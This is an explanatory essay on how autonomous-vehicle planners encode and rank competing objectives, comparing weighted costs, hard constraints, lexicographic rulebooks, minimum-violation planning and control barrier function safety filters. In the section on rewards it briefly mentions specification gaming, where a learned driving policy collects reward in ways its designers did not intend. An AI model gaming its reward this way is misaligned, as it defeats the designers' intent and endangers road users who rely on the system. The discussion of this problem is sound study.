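# Objective and priority design in autonomous vehicles and other safety-critical machines

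## How a self-driving machine is built and where its objectives sit

Self-driving cars, aircraft autopilots and industrial robots are all built to meet several aims at once. A car should avoid collisions, obey traffic law, make progress, ride smoothly and keep out of other people's way. Usually it can do all of these together, but when it cannot, one aim has to give way, and someone must have decided beforehand which one. Objective and priority design is the part of engineering that deals with how to express these aims in a form software can act on and how to rank them. An objective here means anything the builders want the machine to achieve or avoid, however it is coded.

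Conflicts between objectives occur on ordinary roads. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit et al., 2026) describes a scooter rider who fell out of a bike lane in front of a driverless Waymo car. The car swerved left, almost into oncoming traffic, giving up its lane position to avoid hitting the rider. In the other example, a Tesla drove into the oncoming lane to get around a large puddle. Chang and colleagues interpret this as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. That is plausible, but an outside observer can't tell whether the software was protecting comfort or had mistaken the water for an obstacle.

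In a more complicated scene, an automated car is following its lane along a two-way street, and a parked delivery van blocks most of the lane ahead. A cyclist is coming the other way, and an ambulance with its siren on has come up behind. The car's objectives include not hitting the cyclist, leaving the cyclist a comfortable gap, keeping clear of the van's doors, staying on its own side of the centre line, letting the ambulance through, getting the passengers to their destination and giving them a smooth ride. No manoeuvre meets all of these objectives. Crossing the centre line immediately puts the car in the cyclist's way. Waiting behind the van is safer for the cyclist but holds up the ambulance. Squeezing past the van inside the lane, if there is room, brings the car within reach of an opening door.

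A full list of objectives would be longer. Chang and colleagues formally defined 19 driving objectives and do not claim the list is complete. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) also includes fuel consumption, wear on the vehicle and pollution.

### From sensors to steering

Engineers traditionally build driving software as a chain of separate programs, each passing its results to the next. The layout in Autoware's *Architecture 1.0* is typical. Autoware is an open-source driving system that companies and research groups adapt to their own vehicles, and anyone can read its settings.

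Sensing comes first. Cameras pick up colour and lettering, lidar (a laser scanner) measures three-dimensional shape, and radar tracks speed and works in rain and fog. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that safe driverless operation at scale needs all three. In the street scene, this stage passes on images, a cloud of laser points and some radar returns, in which the system has not yet identified a van or a cyclist.

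Detection turns the raw data into a list of objects. In Autoware's *Perception component design*, detectors give each object a class and a position, and a tracker follows it over time and estimates its velocity. The planner also receives the positions of anything solid, without classes, along with a map of blind spots and the state of the traffic lights. This stage already involves some judgements about importance, since the design counts kerbs, trees and walls as obstacles but not grass, smoke, newspapers or plastic bags.

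The prediction stage takes the tracked objects and the map, and outputs possible future paths for each road user with a probability for each. For example, a cyclist will most likely ride straight on but might brake or swerve.

All of this goes to the planner, along with the route and the car's own speed. The planner is the part of the software that chooses the path and speed for the next few seconds. Autoware's *Planning component design* defines its output as a trajectory, a series of positions, speeds and accelerations that are a tenth of a second apart and usually cover ten seconds. For the blocked lane, the trajectory might have the car stop behind the van and stay there, or wait for the cyclist and then ease left. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), the control stage converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

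The chain is weak because each stage has only the information the previous one passed on. Autoware's detectors can output twelve classes, including car, truck, bus, bicycle and animal, but there is no class for ambulances. Unless someone adds one or provides another signal, an ambulance behind the self-driving vehicle reaches the planner as an ordinary truck or car, and the planner cannot apply a rule about giving way to ambulances.

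Many newer systems merge the stages. In the narrowest version of end-to-end driving, one neural network turns camera images into steering commands, with no intermediate output that an engineer could read as "van" or "cyclist". *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the term now covers much more. Many influential end-to-end systems still detect objects, build maps or estimate which space is occupied, but engineers train the parts together towards the final driving plan. In a modular chain, by contrast, a team may train its detector towards a detection score that is only weakly related to good planning.

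Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a merged design of this kind. The parts of the model exchange learned embeddings, which are long lists of numbers with no fixed human meaning, and training signals run back through the whole chain. The model also outputs explicit objects and road features so that other software can check the result. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* observes that Tesla and the British company Wayve describe their systems in similar terms, although Waymo adds a fast module that fuses data from its different sensors. Once the stages merge, many of the objectives move from settings files into the examples and scores that engineers use in training, where they are harder to find.

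### The five forms of an objective

A training loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's output is, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. One simple loss for driving measures the distance between the path the network proposes and the path a human driver took in the same place. The objective is then roughly to drive like the people in the recordings. If the human driver passed midway between the van and the cyclist, a path 40 centimetres too far left has the same loss as one 40 centimetres too far right, even though one brings the car closer to the van and the other brings it closer to a person.

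A detection threshold sets how confident the detector must be before it adds an object to the list. One of Autoware's detectors has a separate minimum score for each class of object in each of four distance bands out to 200 metres, and all default to 0.1. Lowering the threshold means the car misses fewer real hazards (false negatives) but brakes more often for hazards that are not there (false positives). This trade-off also figured in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona.

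Planning costs and rewards score what the car might do. Control engineers minimise a cost. In reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, the learner collects a reward at each step and tries to maximise the total. Knox and colleagues treat the design of the two as the same problem. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner*, published the cost with which dozens of Baidu's test cars compared candidate paths:

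C_total = C_smooth + C_obs + C_guidance

The planner scores each path with a weighted sum. It multiplies each objective by a number, adds the results, and takes the path with the lowest total. The smoothness term penalizes departures from the lane's heading and sharp or sudden curves, with a separate weight on each. The guidance term penalizes the squared distance from an ideal line, generally the middle of the lane. The obstacle term is zero while the gap to an obstacle is wide, grows as the gap narrows, and jumps to a very large value inside a safety buffer. Steering round the van raises the smoothness and guidance terms but lowers the obstacle term by far more, so the planner chooses a path round the van.

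Rewards serve a similar purpose during training. Waymo trains its driving model in simulation with rewards and penalties, and a second model, the Critic, identifies poor driving. Waymo says the Critic considers safety, traffic law, smooth turns and comfortable braking. Neither post gives the relative weights of these criteria. A learned driver may also collect reward in ways its designers didn't intend, which researchers call specification gaming.

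A hard constraint, unlike a cost, rules out every action that fails to meet a condition, whatever the effect on other objectives. A soft constraint can be broken at a penalty. Autoware's *Avoidance module for static objects* uses both when it steers round a stopped vehicle. In its example settings, the car must keep at least 0.7 metres from a parked vehicle, since a door may open, and a soft margin adds up to 0.3 metres where the road has room. The hard minimum is 0.2 metres for a vehicle that has stopped in traffic.

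Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a blocked lane almost identical to the one in the street scene. With both lane boundaries as hard constraints, the car braked to a stop behind the obstacle and had no way to continue. The car and the obstacle then formed a bigger obstacle for everyone behind, which in the street scene means the ambulance. With the boundaries as soft constraints, the car went around the obstacle through the other lane or along the shoulder, depending on which route carried the smaller penalty. In the version that used the other lane, a hard constraint against hitting other vehicles still kept the car out of that lane while traffic was coming.

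The last form is a rule that chooses between components when several try to control the car at once. In Autoware's *vehicle_cmd_gate*, commands arrive from the planner, an emergency handler and a remote operator. The gate forwards one and applies absolute limits to it, such as how fast the steering may turn. Waymo has a separate validation layer that checks every trajectory its driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop". If the model proposed pulling out in front of the cyclist, this layer should block the move, even if it had scored well on progress.

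Autoware's *Architecture 2.0* extends the idea to whole planners. Learned and rule-based planners each propose trajectories, and a selector discards the unsafe ones and ranks the rest. Version 2.0.0 does not run the selector yet. A sample rule in Autoware's *Detailed Architectural Interface* uses the conventional planner where a detailed map exists and an end-to-end model elsewhere, so whether a street has a detailed map determines which planner's priorities the car follows there.

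### Priorities that nobody wrote down

In an invented example, a planner adds 2 penalty points for each second of delay and 10 for passing a cyclist with less than a metre to spare. The car will wait four seconds (8 points) rather than pass that closely, but it won't wait six (12 points). Together, the two penalties set a priority, because they limit how long the car will wait to give the cyclist a metre of space to five seconds. That limit isn't written anywhere in the code, and the engineers who chose the two penalties may never have spoken to each other.

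Detection thresholds imply the same kind of exchange rate. If a detector's scores were true probabilities, it should report an object of probability p whenever p × (harm of a miss) is greater than (1 − p) × (harm of a false alarm). A threshold of 0.1 is then correct only if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Detector scores are often poor estimates of probability, so the ratio implied by Autoware's default threshold is unknown. Autoware also uses the same default for pedestrians and traffic cones.

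The choice between a constraint and a cost can also imply a ranking. Fan and colleagues call safety the top priority. However, they describe traffic regulations as a "non-negotiable hard constraint", while their path search handles collisions through a cost. That cost is large enough to mark a path as unusable, but a reader who doesn't know its size could conclude that traffic rules rank above avoiding crashes.

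Chang and colleagues score a car's clearance from other vehicles by either its single worst shortfall or the sum of all its shortfalls, and the choice between them can change which trajectory ranks higher. They use rulebooks, which are sets of driving rules in an explicit order of priority, partly because weights leave that order unclear.

### Who sets the numbers

Engineers usually choose the weights on a vehicle's objectives, often by trying a value and watching what the vehicle does. Gerdes and Thornton note that a weight can reflect a real cost, such as wear on the steering, or can simply be adjusted until the vehicle behaves as desired. They suggest that an automated taxi might put more weight on comfort, and an automated ambulance might keep a wider margin from pedestrians.

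Autoware's guides show the process on a university campus with steep, rough roads. Speed bumps there produced ghost points in the laser data, which made the car stop repeatedly when nothing was in its way. *Tuning perception* addresses this by raising the maximum slope that the software accepts as ground from 10 to 30 degrees, with a warning that this may add false negatives. It also raises a height threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 metres, which may remove some real points below that height. Then, because the campus has cats, balls and cones, it lowers the minimum number of laser points that count as an object from ten to one. The first two changes make the car less cautious, while the third makes it more cautious.

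Autoware's *Tuning planning* describes similar changes to the planner's settings. The team forbids the car to use the oncoming lane when it avoids an obstacle, so a car that cannot fit past in its own lane stops. Because this leaves the car stuck more often, the team accepts less clearance in order to keep it in its lane, cutting the soft margin around other cars from 0.5 to 0.3 metres on the grounds that the vehicle is small. The team also turns off steering around pedestrians. It makes the separate module that stops the car for obstacles more cautious by having it react to raw laser points as well as to recognised objects, which it does not do by default.

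This method is reasonable for a small campus vehicle travelling at 15 kilometres an hour, but its only obvious stopping point is behaviour that looks right to the people watching. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a reward function matches the interests of the people it affects. Those people include passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and nearby residents, and the weight each group deserves may differ by region. Knox and colleagues report from experience that designers judge by eye how the trained system drives, then adjust the reward function. They warn that this tuning can have consequences that nobody has examined.

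### Aircraft and industrial robots

Other machines have the same structure. In a fly-by-wire airliner, the pilot's controls send a request to a computer, which moves the control surfaces. When the pilot asks for a manoeuvre beyond the computer's limits, the system needs a rule for choosing between its components, one of which is the pilot. Gerdes and Thornton point out that commercial aviation has tried both letting the pilot override the limits and enforcing them.

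A robot arm on a production line must keep up a work rate, so its motion planner favors faster motions. Where people work close by, a scanner can measure the distance to the nearest person, and a safety controller slows the arm as that distance shrinks and stops it at a fixed limit, which is a hard constraint on the planner. The scanner also has a detection threshold. If the scanner is too sensitive, dust halts the line, and if it is not sensitive enough, it can miss a leg.

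## Ways of ordering objectives: weights, constraints and ranked rules

A planner that cannot satisfy every objective needs a way to compare its options. Most planners use a weighted sum, a hard constraint, a lexicographic order or some mixture of these, and the three methods can lead to different choices even in a simple case. Suppose an automated car can either go now or wait. Going gains 60 metres but ends in a collision with probability p. Waiting gains nothing and, for simplicity, carries no risk.

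### Three answers to one decision

Under a weighted sum, the planner gives each option x the score

S(x) = w₁m₁(x) + w₂m₂(x) + … + w_N m_N(x)

where each m measures one objective and each w is its weight. Here the highest score wins. If the engineers award 1 point per metre and subtract w points for a collision, going has an expected score of 60 − wp and waiting has a score of 0. The car therefore goes whenever p is below 60/w. At p = 5% the switch comes at w = 1,200. With w = 2,000 the car waits at 5%, where going would score −40, and goes at 1%, where going scores +40.

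Even with a penalty of 2,000, the car accepts any risk below 3% to gain 60 metres, and any risk below 30% to gain 600 metres. Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, a computer scientist at Iowa State University, objects to this kind of trade-off in the university's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal* (2026). Raising the weight on safety makes the car more careful, but the car can still give up safety for enough of something else.

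Weighted sums also rule out some compromises, whatever the weights. Suppose three routes past a parked van have penalties for delay and for closeness to a cyclist of 0 and 10, 10 and 0, and 6 and 6. Neither of the extreme routes beats the 6-and-6 route on both counts. But the extremes average 5 and 5, so with any positive weights, at least one of them has a lower total than the compromise. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) list this as a drawback of weighted sums in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, along with the need to retune weights from one scenario to the next.

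With a hard constraint, the planner looks for the best S(x) only among options with g(x) ≤ 0, where g measures how far an option falls short of the required condition. If the condition is a collision probability of at most 2%, then g = p − 0.02, and the car goes at 1% and waits at 5%, whether the gain is 60 metres or 600. (Control barrier functions limit the planner's commands instead, to keep the vehicle within a set of safe states.)

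The planner can't choose an action when every option violates the constraint. If a lorry is closing in from behind, waiting might carry a 3% risk and going a 5% risk. The constraint rules out both, but the car still has to do something.

A lexicographic order compares options the way a dictionary orders words. Each option has a list of costs (c₁, c₂, …, c_N), one for each objective, from most to least important. Option x ranks ahead of option y if x has the lower cost at the first place where their lists differ. A less important objective therefore matters only when options tie on every more important one.

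In the example, going scores (p, 0) and waiting scores (0, 60), where the second number is metres lost. Waiting is preferred whether p is 5%, 1% or one in a billion, however many metres it loses. The car goes only if p is exactly zero, which a prediction of real traffic will almost never give. This result assumes that waiting is safe. If waiting carried a 0.2% risk of a collision from behind and going carried a 0.1% risk of a collision, the car would go under the same ordering.

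### Tolerances

Refusing to move at any p above zero is one example of how strict lexicographic orders can let differences too small to matter decide a choice. Halder and colleagues compare two options with costs (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2). A strict order picks the first option, accepting fifty times the cost on the second objective for an improvement of 0.001 on the first objective. Halder and colleagues propose grouping violations into steps. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h or 1 km/h might fall in the same step, and exceeding it by 10 km/h in a higher one. Lower objectives then decide between options in the same step, which can reverse the original order. Whoever sets the boundaries between steps therefore decides how much extra violation of an important rule to ignore.

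Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives each rule a risk measure ρ and a threshold γ, and counts only the excess:

violation = max(ρ − γ, 0)

With collision probability as the risk measure and a threshold of 2%, neither going nor waiting violates the threshold when p = 1%, so the 60 metres break the tie and the car goes. When p = 5%, going exceeds the threshold by 3 percentage points and the car waits. The 2% hard constraint gave the same results. With the lorry behind, waiting exceeds the threshold by 1 point and going exceeds it by 3, so the car waits, whereas the hard constraint rules out both options.

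Wongpiromsarn works through a longer example, in which a car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Avoiding a collision ranks first, keeping to the lane second, and traffic flow and passenger comfort below that. The car can keep its speed, slow gently, brake hard to a stop, or keep its speed and move one metre sideways. If someone steps out, the violation of the collision rule is the square of the impact speed, which is 225 if the car only keeps its speed, 175 if it slows gently, and 0 if it brakes hard or moves sideways. The chance that someone steps out is 0.1%, unless the car slows gently, which raises it to 1% because some pedestrians take the slowing as an invitation to cross.

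If the designers tolerate a 0.1% chance of a collision, keeping speed is best, since it breaks no other rule. If they tolerate less than that, the car should brake hard or move over, depending on whether a metre's deviation is within the lane rule's tolerance. If they judge each option by its worst case and set the collision threshold between 175 and 225, gentle slowing can be best, although it makes a collision ten times as likely as keeping speed. Changing the risk measures and thresholds can therefore change the decision even when the rules and their ranking stay the same.

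### When weights can reproduce a ranking

With a finite number of options, a weighted sum can always reproduce a ranking of objectives if the top weight is large enough. Suppose there are two costs, c₁ and c₂, and c₁ is more important. Let δ be the smallest non-zero difference in c₁ between any two options, and D the largest difference in c₂. If W is greater than D/δ, the sum Wc₁ + c₂ puts the options in lexicographic order, because any improvement in c₁ lowers the sum by at least Wδ, while c₂ can raise it by at most D, which is smaller. Options that tie on c₁ are ordered by c₂. With more than two objectives, the same step can be repeated, starting with the two least important and working up.

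In the 60-metre example, if p can only be 0, 1% or 5%, then δ is 0.01 and D is 60, so any collision penalty w above 6,000 makes the car wait at every non-zero risk. If p can take any value, a large enough w exists for each non-zero p, but no finite w is large enough for all of them. The engineers have to choose w before they know p, and whatever they choose, the car goes forward under the weighted sum but waits under the lexicographic order whenever p is above 0 and below 60/w.

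No formula that gives each option a single score can represent a rule that always puts lower risk ahead of progress. Suppose a function u did this, giving better combinations of risk and progress higher numbers. At any given risk p, gaining 60 metres must score higher than gaining none, so some fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers) lies between u(p, 0) and u(p, 60). The ranges between these two scores cannot overlap for different risks, because every option with a lower risk scores above every option with a higher one. Each possible risk would then have a fraction of its own. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so u cannot exist.

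Penlington, Zanardi and Frazzoli (2024), in *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, credit the economist Gérard Debreu with publishing this result in 1954. They argue that it makes no practical difference because computers store numbers to a limited precision. This reduces every real problem to the finite case, although the weights needed may be too large to compute with.

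Equivalent weights can also exist for some problems in which costs vary continuously. Halder and colleagues list problems with linear objectives, convex objectives, and objectives that an option either meets or fails. Such weights exist in the linear case because a linear problem with an optimum has one at a corner of the permitted region, and there are only finitely many corners to compare. Driving around obstacles is rarely a linear or convex problem, since a car can pass an obstacle on the left or right but can't go through it.

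### Rulebooks

A lexicographic order requires someone to rank every objective against every other, including pairs on which nobody has a considered view. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe a looser arrangement that they used at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv.

A rule in a rulebook is a function that takes a complete course of events, including the movements of all other road users, and returns a number. The number is zero if the car obeys the rule, and grows with the violation. The choice of measure matters most when the car has to break the rule. For a 45 km/h speed limit, a measure that returns 1 for any speeding gives 46 and 90 km/h the same score. Measuring the time spent above the limit favors a quick return to legal speed, and multiplying that time by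 the excess speed also favors a small excess. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues propose measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision still brakes. They treat every outcome as feasible, so there is always a least bad option.

The rules' priorities form a pre-order, meaning that if rule A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. A pre-order allows two rules to rank equally or to have no ranking relative to each other. Wongpiromsarn suggests leaving the safety of property and the safety of animals unranked against each other.

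The planner treats trajectory x as at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. When every rule ranks either above or below every other rule, this is the lexicographic order.

Censi and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a car approaching an obstacle. The table gives the violation scores for three of their trajectories, but for path length it shows only the order.

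| Rule | a: stop at the obstacle | b: pass within the lane | c: pass across the lane line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked by the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Crosses the lane boundary | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Too close to the obstacle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Path length | shortest | middle | longest |

Suppose that blockage ranks first, path length ranks last, and the lane and clearance rules sit between them, unranked against each other. Trajectory b is worse than a only on path length, and c is worse than a only on path length and the lane rule. Both beat a because they are better on blockage, which ranks higher than those rules. Compared with each other, b is worse on clearance and c is worse on the lane rule. The only rule ranked above either of these is blockage, on which b and c tie, so neither trajectory is at least as good as the other and the rulebook does not determine which to choose.

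A developer can close this gap by ranking one of the two rules above the other. If the lane rule ranks above clearance, the order is b, c, a, and the reverse ranking gives c, b, a. In planning tests for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, the version that ranked the lane rule higher passed a stationary vehicle without leaving the lane, while the version that ranked clearance higher crossed the line to leave more room.

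Censi and colleagues let developers extend a rulebook by adding a priority between unranked rules, adding a new rule below all the existing ones, or merging rules of equal rank into one. They prove that each operation preserves all of the rulebook's existing strict preferences between trajectories. A company could therefore start from an international rulebook and add local rules for each country. But a rule inserted higher up can override existing preferences that depended on the rules below it.

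Merging rules of equal rank into a single rule brings back weights. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describes the weighted sum as the special case in which all rules have equal rank, but that is true only after the rules are merged, since equal rank alone doesn't let a gain on one rule offset a loss on another. In one of nuTonomy's tests, which involved a lane change close to an intersection, the developers merged a rule about changing lanes too late with a rule about sharp turning. They used a constant to convert one into the other, and the size of the constant changed the path. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) instead compares the largest violation within each class of equally ranked rules. If two trajectories break rules in the same highest class, one whose largest violation in that class is 0.35 beats one whose largest is 0.4.

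nuTonomy's production rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, down to not scaring farm animals, in about a dozen ranked groups. The groups may not keep the same order everywhere, and Chang and colleagues reorder whole groups to suit the driving context, because re-ranking every pair of rules would take too long.

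### Computing a plan from ranked rules

A planner can use a ranking to compare trajectories, but it still has to find a good one among an enormous number. The usual approach is minimum-violation planning, which looks for a trajectory that keeps the most important rules and breaks the less important ones as little as possible. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) proposed this for robots whose planners would otherwise report failure if they could not meet the whole specification. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) gave each trajectory a "level of unsafety" for each class of rules and compared the levels lexicographically.

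The most direct method solves one level at a time. The planner in Halder, Christ and Althoff's *Lexicographic Mixed-Integer Motion Planning with STL Constraints* (2023) first computes every state the car can reach without a collision. If no such state exists at the end of the planning period, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre. Otherwise the planner finds the smallest possible violation of the top traffic rule, fixes that value as a constraint, minimises the violation of the next rule, and continues down to passenger comfort. If time runs out, the planner can use the latest solution, which already minimises violations of the higher rules.

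Halder and colleagues tested this planner on 1,780 scenarios from the CommonRoad benchmark. The planner chose only the car's speed along a fixed path. The rules, in order, were to keep a safe distance, avoid braking without reason, respect the speed limit, keep traffic flowing and reach the goal. A planner that treated all five as hard constraints found a solution in only 99 scenarios. One with a separate weight for each rule found a solution every time, but in 832 scenarios it violated at least one rule more than necessary.

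The lexicographic planner never did so, but this was guaranteed because its own solutions defined what was necessary. The team had also tuned the weights on a single scenario. The experiment is therefore good evidence that weights fitted to one scenario transfer badly to others, but weaker evidence of how well weights tuned across many scenarios would do. The lexicographic planner was also slower, averaging 0.33 seconds against the weighted planner's 0.05, because it solved six optimisation problems instead of one.

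Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, avoid solving level by level with what they call a rank-preserving reward. They rank trajectories only by which rules they satisfy. With N rules there are 2^N possible combinations, and the reward gives a better combination a higher score every time:

R = Σ [ a^(N−i+1) · step(ρᵢ) + ρᵢ/N ]

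Here ρᵢ measures how comfortably the trajectory satisfies rule i and is negative if it breaks the rule, and step(ρᵢ) is 1 for a satisfied rule and 0 for a broken one. The proof requires a to be greater than 2 and every ρᵢ to lie between −a/2 and a/2. With three rules and a = 2.01, satisfying them adds 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01 points, from the top rule down. The lower two together add 6.05, and the ρ terms can differ by at most 2.01 in total, so a trajectory that breaks the top rule can make up at most 8.06 points, just short of the 8.12 it loses. Finite weights are enough here because each rule is either satisfied or broken.

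In practice, the planner replaces the step with a steep S-shaped curve because its optimiser requires a smooth function, so the guarantee holds only approximately. It first scores a tree of 7,776 coarse trajectories and then refines the best one. In six simulated scenarios, planning took 0.09 to 0.105 seconds on average and 0.133 seconds at most, on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. The planner was given the exact future movements of other vehicles. The car stopped behind a stationary vehicle if it was going slowly enough. Otherwise, it moved into the next lane if there was a gap and onto the shoulder if there wasn't. Veer and colleagues used the same settings in all six scenarios.

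This reward is weak when two trajectories break the same rules. Suppose the first scores −0.1 on the more important rule and −0.9 on the other, while the second scores −0.2 and −0.1. The first should win under a lexicographic order, but the reward averages the scores and so ranks the second higher. This does not contradict Veer and colleagues' proof, because they left such ties to the designer, but it can still produce bad driving. Penlington and colleagues simulated a car that was still in the oncoming lane just after overtaking. With Veer's reward, it continued straight ahead because moving back would also have broken the lane-centring rule. The car had already broken the rule against driving in the oncoming lane, and a score that only records whether a rule is broken improves little when the car breaks it less.

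Penlington and colleagues use the size of each violation instead. Their cost for N rules is

f(x, λ) = λ^N r₀(x) + λ^(N−1) r₁(x) + … + λ r_(N−1)(x)

where r₀ is the violation of the most important rule. The optimiser raises λ as it runs, so the weights on the higher rules pull further and further ahead. In the 60-metre example, if waiting violates the progress rule by 60, going costs λ²p and waiting costs 60λ. The car goes only when p is below 60/λ, and the range of risks that it accepts shrinks towards zero.

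The method assumes that every violation varies smoothly and that its slope is zero only where the car keeps the rule, which stops the optimiser from settling at a point where the car is still breaking a rule. It also assumes that some finite λ is large enough. One version of the algorithm solves the problem fully before each increase in λ, and takes more computation than solving level by level. Another raises λ at every step of the solver, which can be quicker but does not guarantee that the solver converges at each stage. Penlington and colleagues analyse how the computation grows but give no run times.

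Both versions moved the car back out of the oncoming lane. They also handled a pedestrian who stepped out and froze. At 50 km/h the car could not stop, so it went around the pedestrian through the opposite lane and returned. At 18 km/h it stopped in its own lane. The result for the faster of the two versions relies more on these two case studies, which used the same rulebook, than on proof.

Sorting violations into steps can also produce a single score, which preserves the ranking exactly once the steps are fixed. In a 2026 example from Halder and colleagues, a car approaches a broken-down vehicle, with collisions ranked first, progress second and lane keeping third. Collision scores run from 0 to 1, progress scores from 0 to 6 and lane scores from 0 to 3. Each score gets its own block of binary digits, so the combined score is 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane, which an ordinary optimiser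 can minimise. Overtaking and returning to the lane scores (0, 1, 1), or 5 in total. Keeping to the lane but making little progress scores (0, 5, 0), or 20, and hitting the vehicle scores (1, 4, 0), or 48.

All of these methods need a complete ranking, at least of groups of rules. If some rules are unranked, several trajectories can be best at once, and the planner has to keep track of them all. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (2026) presents an approximate search for such cases. nuTonomy's developers used a simpler method: they added priorities until everything was ranked.

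### Who should set the ranking

Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations should set the most important priorities, those concerning safety and liability, after an informed public debate, rather than leaving them to engineers. Each manufacturer would choose the rest.

In one of the developers' own tests, the planner's input showed two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, with no room to stop. With a single rule against collisions, measured by impact speed, the planner selected a swerve into the opposite lane that would hit the vehicle there, because swerving gave the car more distance in which to brake. The developers then split the rule in two and gave avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding collisions caused by others. Under the new rules, the planner kept the car in its lane and hit the vehicle coming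 the wrong way, even though the impact speed was higher. A manufacturer has a financial interest in that ordering, which the people in the two vehicles may not share.

Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Emilio Frazzoli, who all worked on the 2019 paper, returned to the question in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in February 2026. According to Iowa State University, Slutsky proposes that law could set some base priorities and companies could add others consistent with them. A law might put avoiding harm to humans or property at the top and let each manufacturer decide whether staying in the lane matters more than staying away from the kerb. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) proposes a similar division. Its legal guidelines contain only priorities that no gain elsewhere can outweigh, and leave trade-offs to private modelling. A guideline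 can start with a general rule against collisions and later split it, for example to rank avoiding collisions with highly vulnerable road users above avoiding other collisions.

This division is sensible, but it gives companies more influence than it may seem to. A rule against harming humans or property needs a measure of how badly it was violated, and any single measure has to convert injuries into property damage at some rate. If the law fixes only the ranking of the rules, the manufacturer chooses that rate. Wongpiromsarn likewise expects designers to take a regulator's rulebook and supply the risk measures and thresholds themselves.

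Wongpiromsarn's public argument is also stricter than the mathematics. Iowa State quotes Wongpiromsarn as saying safety should be "a hard limit that the system never crosses". But the same account includes the objection that a hard constraint gives no guidance when the car cannot meet it, and *Risk-Aware Rulebooks* lets designers accept a small probability of a collision. These positions are compatible only if the limit applies to the level of risk, which someone then has to choose.

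Because a minimum-violation manoeuvre breaks rules on purpose, Halder and colleagues propose that a safety operator or an automated verification system approve it before the car performs it, with a fail-safe manoeuvre as the alternative. The Iowa State account focuses more on review after a crash. Because a rulebook identifies every action that is optimal under its priorities, a regulator or court could ask whether the car's action was one of them. In Wongpiromsarn's pedestrian example, however, keeping speed, slowing gently, braking hard and moving over can each be optimal under the same ranking. An investigator would also need to know which risk measures and thresholds the company had chosen.

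## Safety limits enforced by the controller

A ranking of rules protects people only if the planner finds a trajectory that respects it. Engineers can add a second layer of protection, called a safety filter, between the planner and the brakes. The filter checks each command and changes any that would lead to an unsafe state. The planner can then be a neural network that nobody has fully checked, provided that the filter is sound and has correct information about the car and the road.

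### Control barrier functions

Many safety filters use a control barrier function, a formula h that is positive while the machine is in a safe state, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. For a car driving towards a stationary obstacle, one choice is

h = d − v²/(2b)

where d is the gap to the obstacle, v is the car's speed and b is the hardest braking the car can manage. The car needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so h is the gap that would remain if it braked fully from now on.

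The filter has to turn this into a limit on the present command. It could forbid h to fall at all, but then the car would have to brake fully from any distance. The barrier condition is looser:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

The constant α is positive and has units of per second. The margin h can fall quickly when it is large, but it must fall more slowly as it shrinks, and at zero it cannot fall at all. With α = 1, a margin of 11.25 metres can shrink to no less than 4.1 metres over the next second.

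The gap shrinks at a rate v, and the speed changes at a rate a, the car's acceleration. The rate of change of h is therefore −v − va/b, and putting this into the condition gives

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with brakes that can slow it at 6 m/s² needs 18.75 metres to stop. If the obstacle is 30 metres away, h is 11.25 metres, and with α = 1 the acceleration limit is 6 × (0.75 − 1) = −1.5 m/s², so the car must brake at 1.5 m/s² or harder. If the planner commands gentle acceleration, the filter replaces it with braking at 1.5 m/s². If the planner commands braking at 3 m/s², the filter leaves the command unchanged. In general, the filter selects the permitted command closest to the planner's.

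The value of α determines how early the filter intervenes. At 15 m/s, the car may coast until it is 48.75 metres from the obstacle if α is 0.5, 33.75 metres if α is 1, and 26.25 metres if α is 2. All three values prevent a collision if the model of the brakes is right. They differ in how much they slow the car and how hard it brakes later, so choosing α involves another trade-off of progress and comfort against safety margin.

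*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a theorem from the 1940s, whose condition restricted the machine only at the edge of the safe set. The newer condition applies everywhere inside the set, which lets the controller act gradually. The paper also shows that this condition is no stricter than necessary. If any controller can keep the machine inside a closed, bounded safe set, then, under mild assumptions, a function describing that set meets the barrier condition.

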